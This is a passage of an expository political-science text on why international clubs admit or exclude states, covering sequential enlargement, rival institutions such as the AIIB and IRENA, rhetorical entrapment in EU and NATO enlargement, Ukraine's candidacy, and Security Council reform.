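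Old rules have outlasted the balance of power that produced them. Lipscy found that, among G7 members, Germany, Italy and Japan have had fewer IMF votes relative to their economic size than the wartime Allies for more than half a century. The permanent members of the UN Security Council are still the main victors of 1945. But neither case shows that founders must restrain themselves to make rules last. The United States kept a veto over major IMF decisions, and dissatisfied members may have stayed only because they had no alternative.

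### Starting deep and admitting states in sequence

Founders can also protect their rules by choosing who helps to write them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, note that many organizations begin with far fewer states than their designers eventually hope to include. They argue that this can be a rational strategy, because an organization tends to reach deeper cooperation, meaning more demanding commitments, if the states keenest to cooperate begin alone and admit the others over time than if all the states start together.

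Suppose six states prefer rules of depth 9, 8, 7, 5, 4 and 2, and each likes a rule less the further it is from its own preference. If all six start together and decide by majority, they settle at about 6, because three want more than that and three want less. If the three that want the deepest rules start alone, they choose 8, the middle of their preferences. The other three then join one at a time, and the resulting depth depends on how many votes are needed to change it.

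| Members' preferred depths | Depth if a majority can change it | Depth if a change needs three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9, 8, 7, 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 9, 8, 7, 5, 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 2 | 7 | 8 |

Under majority rule, the fifth member creates a majority of three for lowering the depth to 7. The depth stays at 7 when the sixth state joins, because only three of the six want to go lower. Starting small therefore leaves the club somewhat deeper than a joint start would, even under majority rule. Keeping the original depth of 8 requires a threshold above two-thirds, because four of the six states prefer a lower depth and four votes would meet a two-thirds threshold.

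The voting rule also affects whether the founders want to enlarge. If a simple majority can change the depth of cooperation, the founders that prefer 9 and 8 have reason to stop at four members. If a change needs a three-quarters majority, they can admit all three newcomers and keep the depth at 8. Founders who can lock in their rules may therefore be more willing to admit new members. But the three-quarters rule also makes it hard to correct a bad decision or deepen cooperation further.

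A state will join a deep club only if it prefers membership to staying out. Suppose a state gains 1.25 from membership for every state already inside, and loses 1 for each point between its preferred depth and the club's. The state that prefers 5 then gains 3.75 by joining the three founders and loses 3 from a depth of 8, so it joins. The next gains 5 and loses 4, and the last gains 6.25 and loses 6, so they join too. If the founders had approached the last state first, it would have refused, because it would have gained only 3.75 and lost 6. If membership were worth only 0.9 for every state inside, none of the three would join, and the deep club would stay at three members.

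The European Community is the usual example. In the argument Gilligan (2004) describes, the six founders went ahead without states that were less keen on integration because including them would have produced a shallower Treaty of Rome, the Community's founding treaty of 1957. But nobody can observe the treaty that a larger group would have written. Gilligan objects that breadth and depth conflict only if every member must adopt the same policy. If reluctant states can accept lighter obligations, they can join without holding the others back.

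### The fisheries policy of 1970

A club can also adopt a new rule shortly before newcomers gain a vote. At the end of June 1970, as accession talks with Britain, Denmark, Ireland and Norway opened, the Community's six members agreed on the principles of a common fisheries policy, which they adopted that October. Its central rule gave fishing boats from any member equal access to the waters of all the others.

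The applicants had much richer fishing grounds than the six, so they stood to lose from this rule, and they had no vote on it. Once it was Community law, the six could present it as part of what every new member had to accept. The six also had other reasons to act, since the Treaty of Rome already provided for a common policy on fish as well as farm products, and the Commission had made proposals in 1968. But the timing suggests that the six wanted the rule in place before the applicants could vote against it.

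Unlike the depth example, this case was mainly about who would get the fish. The applicants won a partial exemption. Until the end of 1982, members could reserve the first six miles from their coasts, and twelve miles in some areas, for boats that traditionally fished there. The founders kept their rule, but voters in Norway, one of the four applicants, rejected membership in September 1972, partly because of fishing.

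The equal-access rule became far more valuable in 1977, when the Community's members extended their fishing zones to 200 miles. It then covered much larger areas off Britain and Ireland than anyone had bargained over in 1970. The newcomers never got the rule repealed, but a settlement in 1983 gave each country fixed shares of the catch and extended the coastal exemption, which members have renewed since.

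Greenland, which had entered the Community as part of Denmark, left in 1985, largely over fishing. Britain left the EU in 2020 and regained legal control of access to its waters. In May 2025 it agreed to keep them open to EU boats until 2038, in a wider deal that also promised easier food exports to the EU.

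## Rival institutions built by excluded states

States that a club shuts out, or that have too little say inside it, can work through a different institution instead. In *Contested multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) use the title term for cases in which an institution with settled rules already covers an issue, and a dissatisfied coalition moves its activity to a different institution whose rules or practices conflict with the older ones or significantly modify them. The coalition may include members of the older institution, outsiders or both. The term does not cover disputes inside one organization, such as a clash between the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

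Morse and Keohane call it regime shifting when the coalition takes the issue to a body that already exists. During the 1980s, American companies wanted stronger patent protection abroad, but developing countries were pressing for weaker standards at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), where each country has one vote. The United States and other rich countries therefore moved the subject to the trade talks that created the WTO. Developing countries expected to discuss little more than counterfeit goods, but as part of the WTO's single undertaking they had to accept minimum standards for intellectual property that members can enforce through its dispute procedure.

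The other form is competitive regime creation, in which the coalition founds a new body. This takes more work, but the founders can choose the members, the voting rules and the mission.

### Excluded states and dissatisfied members

The rich countries belonged to WIPO when they bypassed it, and dissatisfied members also created most well-known rival institutions. The European Free Trade Association (EFTA) is a clearer case of a club built by outsiders. Britain and six other countries founded it in 1960, after France ended talks on a wider free trade area that would have linked them to the European Community.

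An excluded state wants to join the older club, so the club has to enlarge to satisfy it, but a member that feels under-represented wants more votes or a change of policy, which the club can grant without admitting anyone.

A dissatisfied member can put pressure on an institution by threatening to withhold money, as Japan did at the World Bank. An excluded state has no contributions to withhold, but it can help build a rival without risking a seat.

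### Why bargaining fails

Morse and Keohane begin with a coalition that has failed to change an institution from inside. If the coalition has no outside option, the institution carries on as before, but if it has one, the institution should normally adapt, because a rival would reduce its authority. A new institution becomes possible when the older one does not believe the threat, or when some of its members block reform.

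A simple example shows why both sides would usually prefer a deal.

| | Members of the older club | Dissatisfied states |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 | 4 |
| The older club makes concessions | 8 | 7 |
| The dissatisfied states build a rival | 6 | 6 |

The rival is worth 9 to its founders, or 6 after subtracting the 3 needed to set it up. Their threat to build it is credible because 6 is more than 4. The older club should therefore make concessions, which leave its members with 8 instead of 6.

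But the club may not know what a rival would cost to build. If the cost were 6, the dissatisfied states would get only 3 from building one, so they would not do it, though they would still have reason to threaten to. The club loses 2 for certain if it makes concessions, and loses 4 if it refuses and the threat is real. It therefore does better on average by refusing if it thinks the chance of a real threat is below one half. Sometimes it will refuse when the threat is real, and the other states will build the rival.

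A veto can also prevent a deal that would benefit most members. A small country that would lose its board seat in a reform may prefer to let excluded states build a rival institution. If the reform needs its consent, that country can block it even when the other members are willing to make concessions.

Morse and Keohane describe both misjudgement and resistance at the World Health Organization (WHO). In 1990, WHO, the UN children's fund UNICEF and three other organizations agreed to create the Children's Vaccine Initiative to speed up vaccine development. WHO took control of it but favoured its own programmes. When critics tried to move the initiative to the World Bank in the late 1990s, WHO closed it. In 2000 a coalition founded the vaccine alliance GAVI outside WHO, with significant support from the Gates Foundation. WHO became a partner in GAVI but lost much of its authority over vaccines.

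Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2015), in *Your Place or Mine?*, model bargaining between a challenger that threatens to create a new institution and a defender that can offer to reform the existing one. They conclude that overlapping institutions appear when interests opposed to the challenger have captured the existing institution. A promise of reform is then less convincing, because those interests could later obstruct the reform.

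Pratt, in *Angling for Influence*, studied the creation of multilateral development banks since 1944. Several states jointly own each of these banks, which lend for development. He argues that states expect their votes to reflect their power and build new banks when talks on redistributing votes fail. To separate this from other reasons for founding a bank, he used the votes that states received when they set up the World Bank at the Bretton Woods conference in 1944. New banks were more likely when votes in existing institutions did not match states' power. This explains why under-represented members build rivals, but is less informative about states that have no votes because they are not members.

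Some institutions make concessions before dissatisfied states leave. In a draft study of World Bank reforms from 1944 to 2018, Carnegie and Clark (2020) found that the Bank usually rewarded its major shareholders' allies. When it was performing badly, it gave more to states that were not their allies, to keep them from causing trouble or leaving. A challenger's chances therefore depend on how well the older institution is performing as well as on the challenger's own strength.

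### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013 to finance projects such as roads, railways and power plants. China already belonged to the World Bank, the IMF and the Asian Development Bank, but considered itself under-represented. The US Congress had not yet approved the IMF's 2010 reform. According to Nordquist and Christoph, the reform doubled members' quotas, the subscriptions that largely determine votes, but did little to change countries' relative shares. It also left unfinished a promised cut in the number of western European seats on the IMF's board.

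The reform took effect in January 2016, the same month the AIIB opened. Competition from the new bank may have encouraged Congress to act, but it cannot have shaped the terms, because IMF members had settled them three years before China proposed the AIIB.

The United States publicly opposed other countries joining the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join anyway, and Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea were also among the bank's 57 founding members. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao note in *The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank* (2023) that governments had to sign the founding agreement before 2016 to qualify as founders, which gave them extra votes and a part in nominating the bank's management. An ally that waited for American opposition to fade would have lost these privileges.

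American allies that joined the rival institution also kept their seats at the World Bank, so they did not have to choose between the two. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2024) found that the United States punished some countries close to it by withholding support for their World Bank proposals. But they describe the punishment as largely symbolic, because the Bank approves almost all proposals with or without American support.

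The AIIB's founding agreement opens membership only to members of the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank, so states excluded from both cannot join. The AIIB also copied some of the arrangements that had frustrated China elsewhere. China holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block major decisions, as the United States can at the IMF. Heldt and Schmidtke count at least 27 multilateral development banks and conclude that the main features of governance designed at Bretton Woods still shape the field.

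The AIIB has since almost doubled its membership. AIIB (2025) reported that Colombia's approval that November brought the total to 111, including 58 from outside the region. The total, which includes states that have not finished joining, was the same in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *AIIB annual meeting eyes greater development impact, innovation* (2026). By then the bank had approved more than $79 billion for over 400 projects. The United States and Japan remain outside. China has also used this method in AI by proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization.

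### Competition and cooperation with the World Bank

Qian and colleagues examined whether the AIIB drew borrowers away from the World Bank, using data on World Bank projects in 155 countries from 1992 to 2019. They estimated that the developing countries that helped found the AIIB started about 22 per cent fewer World Bank infrastructure projects a year than they would have without it. The number of projects in other fields, such as health and education, did not fall.

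The drop was largest in 2017, and by 2019 the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero, so it may have been temporary. They ended their analysis in 2019 because the pandemic would have distorted later figures.

World Bank lending also fell among AIIB founders that had not yet received an AIIB project, so AIIB loans did not simply replace World Bank loans. These governments may have been signalling that they wanted reform, or waiting for the new bank to lend to them. The AIIB took an average of seven months to move a project from concept to approval, while the World Bank took more than two years to move one from concept to first payment, which includes steps after approval.

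The World Bank has both competed and worked with the AIIB. Other development institutions co-financed four of the first seven projects the AIIB approved. In September 2026 the AIIB announced a loan to a factory in Türkiye alongside the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, and in October the two banks signed an updated cooperation agreement, as AIIB (2026) reported. This cooperation counts against the possibility, discussed in Brookings' *China's emerging institutional statecraft* (2017), that China would build a network of institutions to oppose and undermine those led by the United States.

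There is less evidence that the AIIB won China a much larger role in the World Bank. A 2018 reform raised China's voting share from under 4.5 per cent to about 5.7 per cent, but Vestergaard and Wade found that it left the country badly underrepresented.

The World Bank may have responded to rival lenders by doing its job better. According to The Loop's *Do multilateral lenders perform better under competition?*, competition improves the World Bank's performance, while at other development banks it may expose a lack of staff and expertise. Better service gives borrowers less reason to leave and does not require the largest shareholders to give up votes.

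### The International Renewable Energy Agency

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) grew out of a dispute over policy rather than votes. Industrialized countries had founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974 after the first oil shock, and it concentrated on fossil fuels. Germany, supported by Denmark and Spain, thought the IEA could not give renewable energy the attention it needed. All three were IEA members. Van de Graaf (2013), in *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance*, attributes their decision to build a separate agency to domestic preferences and institutional capture.

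The IEA's staff and the United States opposed the plan for IRENA, but 75 states signed its founding agreement in January 2009. According to Morse and Keohane, the agreement had well over 100 signatories four years later, including the United States and all but two of the other IEA members. Defenders of an older institution can therefore join a rival, as well as make concessions, compete with it or ignore it. Joining gives them a say in the rival's rules but also helps it become established.

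Faude and Fuß found that IRENA's creation led to conflicts between major industrialized and industrializing countries, while the AIIB's led to coordination with the older banks. One likely reason is that IRENA's founders wanted different energy policies, while China mainly wanted more influence over development lending, and banks can fund projects together even if their members disagree about voting power.

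Morse and Keohane note that the IEA became more positive about renewable energy after IRENA's creation, and they saw signs that the two agencies were growing closer. But falling wind and solar prices gave the IEA another reason to change.

The IEA also partly opened up to outsiders. Its rules limited full membership to countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, which excluded China and India. In 2015 it offered partial membership, called association, and China, Indonesia and Thailand accepted. Such countries were using a growing share of the world's energy, which is a simpler explanation for the change than competition from IRENA.

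### Whether rivals make older clubs enlarge

A rival can make an older club more willing to admit outsiders, but it can also make the outsiders less willing to join. In the payoff example, the dissatisfied states would have accepted concessions worth 7 before they built their own institution. Once the cost of 3 is sunk, the rival is worth 9 to them. A merger would give the two sides a total of 15, so an offer above 9 would leave the older club's members with less than the 6 they already have. An offer that would have prevented a rival may therefore come too late to win its members back.

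EFTA relieved the pressure for a time, but it was a weak substitute for the Community's larger market. Britain applied to join the Community in 1961, little more than a year after helping to found EFTA, and five of EFTA's seven founders eventually joined. But the Community did not rush to admit them, and France vetoed Britain's first two applications.

The example also assumes that a state must choose between the clubs. When it can belong to both, as most AIIB members do, joining the rival does not reduce its demand for membership or more votes in the older club.

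Rivals often grow quickly because they need members to gain money and standing. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative with ten other countries in 2003 to make it easier to search ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. By late 2012 it had more than 100 participants, though China, India, Brazil and South Africa stayed out. IRENA and the AIIB also grew. But rivals that fail early attract less attention, so these examples probably make recruiting members look easier than it is.

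New members join rival institutions for different reasons. *Does institutional proliferation undermine cooperation?*, a study of climate institutions, distinguishes "deepeners", which join new bodies because they think cooperation is moving too slowly, from "fragmenters", which think it is moving too quickly and join to weaken it. An older club might satisfy deepeners by setting stricter rules. Fragmenters are harder to win over, because admitting them on terms they would accept could mean weakening the rules for everyone.

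The pressure to enlarge also depends on how much harm a rival can do. A second development bank gives borrowers more money and choice, so the World Bank can tolerate one. But a group of suppliers that sold the missile parts MTCR members refuse to sell would defeat the MTCR's purpose. MTCR members would then have a much stronger reason to admit the rival's members, though under consensus rules a single member could still keep them out.

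## Legitimacy deficits, rhetorical entrapment and socialization

States too weak to build a rival institution can still dispute a club's right to make decisions that affect them. If many do, the club has a legitimacy deficit, meaning that it claims more authority than those affected by its decisions accept.

Such a deficit can make staying small more burdensome, because outsiders may comply less willingly with rules they did not help write. In the spillover example, a club of ten had almost no reason to grow when controlling each outsider added only 0.1 to a member's burden. If resentment raised this to 0.75, each member's burden would be 42.5 in a club of ten but 40 in a club of twenty. Doubling the membership would then be worthwhile if the new members followed the rules without further pressure.

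It is unclear how often this happens. Most governments on FATF's early blacklists, for example, complied even though they had no vote on its rules.

A legitimacy deficit also helps members who want to enlarge for other reasons, since they can present enlargement as fair. It can hurt the reputation of members that call for openness elsewhere while keeping others out of the club. But members can often answer general complaints with something less than membership, as FATF did when it let outsiders attend its meetings as guests, so an applicant that wants a vote needs an argument that only membership can answer.

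### How rhetorical entrapment works

Schimmelfennig, in *The Community Trap* (2001), described how such an argument can succeed. He wanted to explain why the EU opened the way to membership for formerly communist states although most of its members had material reasons not to. He calls the strategic use of arguments based on a community's own norms "rhetorical action". It produces rhetorical entrapment when opponents cannot openly reject a claim because it follows from principles they have publicly endorsed. The process runs as follows:

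1. The members declare a principle, for example that their organization is open to every European democracy.
2. An outsider argues that it meets the principle and claims membership.
3. The outsider and its supporters inside the club shame the opponents by pointing out that their conduct contradicts their words.
4. The opponents stop objecting in public, because an open refusal would damage their standing.
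5. The members make a commitment, which opponents would have to contradict if they resisted the next step.

Nobody has to be sincere for this to work. Supporters may want enlargement for selfish reasons, and opponents may go on disliking it.

Opponents can reject the principle, question the motives of those who invoke it, or deny that it covers the applicant. Entrapment is therefore most likely when the principle is clear, its advocates are credible, the applicant plainly meets the standard, and the opponents care what other members think of them.

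A series of small steps can trap a government that would have vetoed enlargement if it had faced the whole decision at once. Each step makes enlargement more likely, and each is harder to block than the last because blocking it would contradict more of the government's own promises.

| Step | Rise in the chance of enlargement | Expected loss from staying silent | Reputation lost by blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
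| A friendly statement | 10 points | 0.6 | 1 |
| A promise in principle | 20 points | 1.2 | 2 |
| Help with preparations | 30 points | 1.8 | 3 |
| Opening of talks | 40 points | 2.4 | 4 |

At every step, a government loses less by staying silent than by blocking, yet its expected losses add up to the full 6. A government that foresaw this would have blocked the first step and lost only 1. The trap therefore works best on governments that are short-sighted or care little about distant losses. Schimmelfennig notes that the EU's reluctant members did not expect to have to honour their early promises for a long time.

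### The EU's eastern enlargement

Of the EU's twelve members in the early 1990s, only Britain, Denmark and Germany pressed for an early and firm commitment to eastern enlargement.

Schimmelfennig explains most governments' positions by geography and money. In 1996 Germany produced 27 per cent of the EU's output but supplied 41 per cent of its exports to central and eastern Europe. France produced 18 per cent of the output and supplied 7 per cent of those exports. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland gained most from the EU budget, and poorer newcomers would compete with them for that money. Britain traded little with the region, but its Conservative governments apparently hoped that a wider EU would integrate less deeply.

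Enlargement was likely to be expensive for the EU. According to one estimate that Schimmelfennig cites, the applicants' combined economy was only 3 per cent of the size of the EU's, but they had 44 per cent as much productive land and 30 per cent as much farm output. Farm and regional policies took up about 80 per cent of the EU budget. Estimates suggested that enlargement would increase the budget by between 20 per cent and two-thirds unless the EU reformed these policies.

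A reluctant member may accept enlargement if others compensate it or can credibly threaten to leave it behind. Schimmelfennig thinks neither condition held. The applicants could not credibly threaten to close their markets, because the EU accounted for about 40 to 65 per cent of most applicants' trade, while they accounted for at most about 5 per cent of its members' external trade on average. They could not credibly threaten to become unstable either, because their governments wanted stability for their own sake. Even Germany did only 9 per cent of its trade with the applicants' region and well over half with its EU partners, so it could not plausibly leave them to form a new union with the east. The supporters of enlargement therefore lacked what Gruber calls go-it-alone power.

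Bargaining of this kind should lead to association, a form of partial membership. Association gave EU firms better access to eastern markets while allowing members to limit imports of steel, textiles and food. It gave the associates no votes, farm subsidies or regional aid, but they preferred it to nothing. At first the EU offered only association. In December 1991, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed association agreements that recognized membership as their own goal but not as the EU's.

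In June 1993, however, EU leaders agreed in Copenhagen that the associated countries "shall become members". In March 1998 the EU began negotiations with the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia. Schimmelfennig argues that the two sides' material bargaining power had not changed enough to explain this shift.

He looks instead to what the members had promised. The Community's founding treaty called on other European peoples to join and let any European state apply. During the Cold War, western leaders could praise a united Europe without having to act on it, because no communist state was about to apply. After 1989 the applicants quoted these statements back to them, and supporters inside the EU did the same. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, criticized governments for making "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposing trade concessions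 on Monday.

France's conduct supports this account. According to an adviser's memoirs, President Mitterrand felt that resisting enlargement put him in a morally awkward position. In 1991 France signed treaties supporting the membership hopes of Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, but it continued to obstruct a commitment by the EU as a whole. Hungary's prime minister then said publicly that he trusted Mitterrand's word, which made breaking it more embarrassing.

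Most of the other evidence is that member governments stayed silent. For instance, the Commission added a line to the draft association agreements saying that the agreements would help the associates towards membership. This went beyond its instructions, but no member formally objected. A government may also stay silent because it is content, or because it plans to fight later over the terms. Schimmelfennig acknowledges that he has no direct evidence that concern for credibility produced the decision.

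The choice of applicants is another test of whether shared norms mattered. All five countries invited to negotiate had the best possible rating for political rights from the research group Freedom House, and the second-best for civil liberties. Of the five associated countries left for later, only Lithuania matched them. This fits an explanation based on shared norms, but the invited countries were also ahead in economic reform, so a theory based on costs could explain much of the pattern.

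### NATO and the Partnership for Peace

NATO faced a similar choice. In 1994 it launched the Partnership for Peace, which offered former communist states joint exercises and consultation but no promise of mutual defence. *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024) explains that a purely material analysis would predict this partnership rather than membership, just as it would predict association with the EU. Through the partnership, NATO's members could improve stability in the east without taking on more territory to defend or worsening relations with Russia. Yet they invited the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland to join in 1997 and admitted them in 1999.

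The rhetorical explanation for NATO's enlargement is much the same as for the EU's. NATO's 1949 founding treaty commits its members to democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law, and allows them to invite other European states to join. The new democracies could argue that they belonged to the community NATO was created to defend.

NATO's enlargement is weaker evidence for the theory than the EU's, because the United States came to support it and supplied most of the alliance's military strength. Reluctant allies therefore had a material reason to agree, whereas no supporter of enlargement in the EU had comparable power over the other members.

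### Changed behaviour and changed beliefs

Rhetorical entrapment silences a government without changing what it wants, whereas socialization also changes its beliefs. Socialization can be partial, since a government can learn the role of a good member without believing in the norms behind it, a distinction made by Thomas Risse, a contributor to Leuffen and colleagues. Entrapment requires only that a government learn the role, because one that cares about its reputation can be shamed whether or not it believes in the norms.

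Scholars disagree about how deeply norms changed EU governments. Ulrich Sedelmeier has argued that governments had internalized the norms, so they used the language of European unity sincerely and trapped themselves. *The Three Logics of EU Enlargement* (Piedrafita and Torreblanca, 2004) describes another possibility, in which governments exchange reasons and are willing to be persuaded by a better argument.

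One way to distinguish rhetorical entrapment from socialization is to look at what governments do when shaming has less effect. At EU summits, leaders hardly disputed the goal of accession but struggled to agree on even minor trade concessions to the applicants. If they had come to see these countries as partners with a rightful claim, they would probably have been more generous. This suggests that many governments had changed their public position more than their beliefs.

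The distinction between entrapment and socialization affects how long a commitment lasts. An entrapped government may back out once doing so no longer hurts its reputation, but a socialized government is less likely to want to. The same applies to new members. Hungary was among the best-rated applicants in 1997, but Viktor Orbán's governments later weakened its democratic institutions. The reforms a country makes to gain admission are weak evidence that its politicians have permanently adopted the club's norms.

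### Material explanations of the eastern enlargement

Schimmelfennig's argument depends on the claim that granting the new countries full membership was a bad bargain for most existing EU members. Moravcsik and Vachudova (2003), in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement*, dispute this. The ten countries then expected to join added less than 5 per cent to the EU's output, so the effect on existing members would be modest. They would also add 100 million consumers to the single market and make the EU's borders more stable. Moravcsik and Vachudova cite a study that put the existing members' long-term gain at about €10 billion, more than the cost to the EU budget.

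The newcomers stood to gain more than the existing members, so they had to accept worse terms. The EU limited its payments to them to 4 per cent of their output, gave their farmers lower subsidies at first, and could make their citizens wait up to seven years for the right to work anywhere in the EU. Moravcsik and Vachudova accept that idealism played a supporting role, but argue that it flourishes when it costs little.

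Even if enlargement brought an overall gain, the members that expected to lose could have vetoed it. Christina Schneider argues in *Conflict, Negotiation and European Union Enlargement* that they did not because the winners compensated them. In the 1980s Spain's 17,000 fishing boats outnumbered those of all existing members combined, and France and Ireland threatened to delay its accession. Spain agreed to wait seven to ten years for full fishing rights. Greece feared losing regional aid to Spain and Portugal, so Germany paid more into the EU budget to fund extra programmes for the Mediterranean members.

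Suppose enlargement is worth 10 to the applicants and 4 to its supporters in the club, but leaves a reluctant member 3 worse off. If the applicants give up 2.5 for a few years and the supporters contribute 1 to compensate the reluctant member, it ends up 0.5 ahead. With entrapment alone, it would end up 3 behind. *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations* (Schneider 2011) points out that enlargement may even be an opportunity for weak members, because they can demand benefits in return for their consent.

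The order of events gives mixed evidence about which explanation is better. Piedrafita and Torreblanca note that in 1992 the EU agreed a budget that doubled regional spending in its poorer members, and they consider this crucial to the later turn towards enlargement. That supports Schneider's theory. But the budget ran only to 1999, before any eastern state joined, so it did not settle how the EU would share the costs of enlargement. When negotiations began in 1998, the members still had not agreed on the main reforms. Schneider's theory can allow for this, because each member could still veto the final treaties.

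In a 2005 study, the political scientist Lars Skålnes put more weight on security. The wars in Yugoslavia showed EU governments how instability nearby could harm them. In December 1999, six months after the war in Kosovo ended, they agreed to open negotiations with the remaining five associated countries. Two of these, Bulgaria and Romania, bordered Yugoslavia, but Latvia and Lithuania were far from the fighting. Schimmelfennig maintains that external threats explain neither the timing of the EU's decisions nor its choice of candidates.

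The material and rhetorical explanations are easier to reconcile if they apply to different stages. Schimmelfennig now explains the decision in principle to enlarge by rhetorical action, and the terms of accession by bargaining. On this view, shaming the existing members helped the applicants get a promise of membership, and accepting worse terms was part of what they gave in exchange.

Material interest does not guarantee quick enlargement either. Vachudova (2014), in *EU Leverage and National Interests in the Balkans*, argued that members still saw further enlargement as in their national interest, but no state has joined the EU since Croatia in 2013.

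### Sedelmeier's study of vetoes

If reputation restrains governments, they should rarely veto an applicant for reasons that the club's norms do not allow. Sedelmeier tests this on the EU and NATO in his contribution to Leuffen and colleagues. He interprets the theory as consistent with two kinds of veto. A member may object on grounds that the norms permit, such as an applicant's failure to respect the club's rules. A member that has itself moved away from liberal democracy may also veto an applicant, because shaming has less effect on it.

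Sedelmeier lists eleven vetoes at various stages of accession since 1963.

| Fit with the theory | Number | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Fits | 3 | Cyprus against Türkiye in the EU; Türkiye and Hungary against Sweden in NATO |
| Unclear | 4 | France against Britain, twice; France, Denmark and the Netherlands against Albania; Bulgaria against North Macedonia |
| Does not fit | 4 | Greece against North Macedonia, in NATO and the EU; France against North Macedonia; Slovenia against Croatia |

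In his discussion he also counts four contradictory cases, but he includes Bulgaria's veto and treats Greece's two cases as one. The clearest failures are Greece's dispute over the name "Macedonia" and Slovenia's over its sea border with Croatia. Both governments were democratic, and neither could justify its veto under the shared norms. Greece kept up its vetoes for about ten years.

The test is also lenient, since two of the three successes count only because the governments that cast the vetoes had moved away from liberal democracy. However, a list of vetoes omits every case in which a government wanted to object but kept quiet, which is the main effect the theory predicts.

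Schimmelfennig replies that formal vetoes are rare because members usually object earlier and more quietly. He would also count the many times the EU refused to advance an application, as well as the times it agreed. He adds that the cases that do not fit his theory come from before the EU had firmly established its democratic standard for membership, or after agreement on that standard broke down around 2005. This may be right, but it limits the theory to a fairly short period.

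Domestic politics is one reason shaming has become less effective. Governments could largely ignore public opposition to the 2004 enlargement, but enlargement has since become a contested issue in elections and referendums. A leader who fears losing votes at home has more reason to put up with criticism in Brussels. The European Democracy Hub considers member states' domestic politics the most likely reason the current enlargement process would fail.

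### Governments that do not care about shame

Shaming works only on a government that wants its critics' approval. In Leuffen and colleagues, Risse points out that the EU can remind Orbán of his commitments to the rule of law repeatedly without effect. Appeals to shared values also failed to move Türkiye and Hungary when Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO. Türkiye lifted its veto on Sweden after a series of deals.

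Risse thinks arguments can still influence undecided governments and voters. Even leaders who lie about their motives need an audience that believes some claims are true and some conduct is legitimate. Schimmelfennig agrees that entrapment fails when leaders no longer care what the West thinks of them, but he argues it can work on insincere leaders who still care.

Sandra Lavenex, another contributor, describes a different way to escape rhetorical entrapment, which she calls organized hypocrisy. The EU affirms refugees' right to seek asylum in its speeches and laws but makes it hard for them to reach its territory. Schimmelfennig replies that the EU promises membership only to European states, so non-European refugees cannot use that promise to claim a place in the community. Outsiders can therefore use a club's principles to claim membership only if those principles cover them.

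### Ukraine's candidacy

Ukraine applied to join the EU in February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion began. Its chances looked poor. Dutch voters had rejected the EU's association agreement with Ukraine in a referendum, and the Netherlands had ratified it only after all the members stated that the agreement did not promise membership. Yet Ukraine became a candidate in June 2022, and EU leaders decided in December 2023 to open negotiations.

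Antoaneta Dimitrova, writing in Leuffen and colleagues, attributes much of this change to rhetorical action. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told European audiences that Ukrainians were fighting for the freedom and democracy on which the EU was founded. The EU's leaders soon said the same, which made it harder for them to refuse membership. In August 2023 Charles Michel, president of the European Council, urged the EU to be ready to enlarge by 2030.

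The war itself is the obvious alternative explanation. Dimitrova argues that the war was not enough, because the United States, Britain and Canada supported Ukraine without offering it a place in a political union. The EU had also known for years that Russia was trying to gain influence in the western Balkans, but it did not speed up accession there. These comparisons are useful, but the invasion was a much greater shock than Russia's earlier efforts in the Balkans. Zelenskyy's appeals also began when the invasion did, so nobody can say how the EU would have responded to the war without them.

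Schimmelfennig largely accepts Dimitrova's account but thinks the principle has changed. In the 1990s applicants had to show that they were liberal democracies. In 2022 Ukraine's defense of the European order against Russia counted most, and EU leaders said little about the country's progress in fighting corruption or strengthening the rule of law. He expects these issues to return if the threat recedes or accession comes closer.

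Material interests also still matter. Poland, Hungary and Slovakia banned imports of Ukrainian grain in September 2023 to protect their farmers. Orbán threatened for weeks to veto the opening of negotiations, then left the room in December while the other leaders approved it. As part of a deal, the Commission released €10.2 billion for Hungary that it had frozen over rule-of-law breaches.

Lehne (2025) contrasts fast-moving geopolitics with EU enlargement, which is slow and easy to stop. The EU formally opened negotiations with Ukraine in June 2024, but every member must consent to each further stage. Hungary blocked the detailed negotiations from beginning, and by the end of 2025 the EU had not opened any of the six groups of policy areas that the talks must cover.

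## Why many clubs stay closed despite legitimacy pressure

Ukraine could appeal to a treaty that lets any European state apply to join the EU. Most closed clubs have made no such promise to outsiders. Their members may accept that the club looks unfair and still refuse to enlarge it, because a newcomer would weaken something they value more than outsiders' approval.

### Votes and vetoes in the Security Council

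The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorize the use of force. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States hold permanent seats, and each can veto any substantive decision. The number of permanent seats has stayed at five since 1945, although the governments holding two of them have changed.

The UN Security Council has enlarged only once. By 1963 the UN had grown from 51 members to more than 110, largely because colonies in Africa and Asia had become independent. That December the General Assembly voted to add four elected seats, which states hold for two years without a veto. France and the Soviet Union voted against the change, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five permanent members ratified it, as the Charter required, and the Council grew from 11 members to 15 in 1965.

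The permanent members gave up little. Each kept its veto, and when they all agreed, they needed the votes of four of the ten elected members to pass a resolution, up from two of six.

New permanent seats with vetoes would have a larger effect. If each veto holder independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.9, all five current holders accept it with probability 0.59, but with eleven holders the probability would be 0.31. An existing permanent member could still block whatever it disliked, but would find it much harder to get anything passed.

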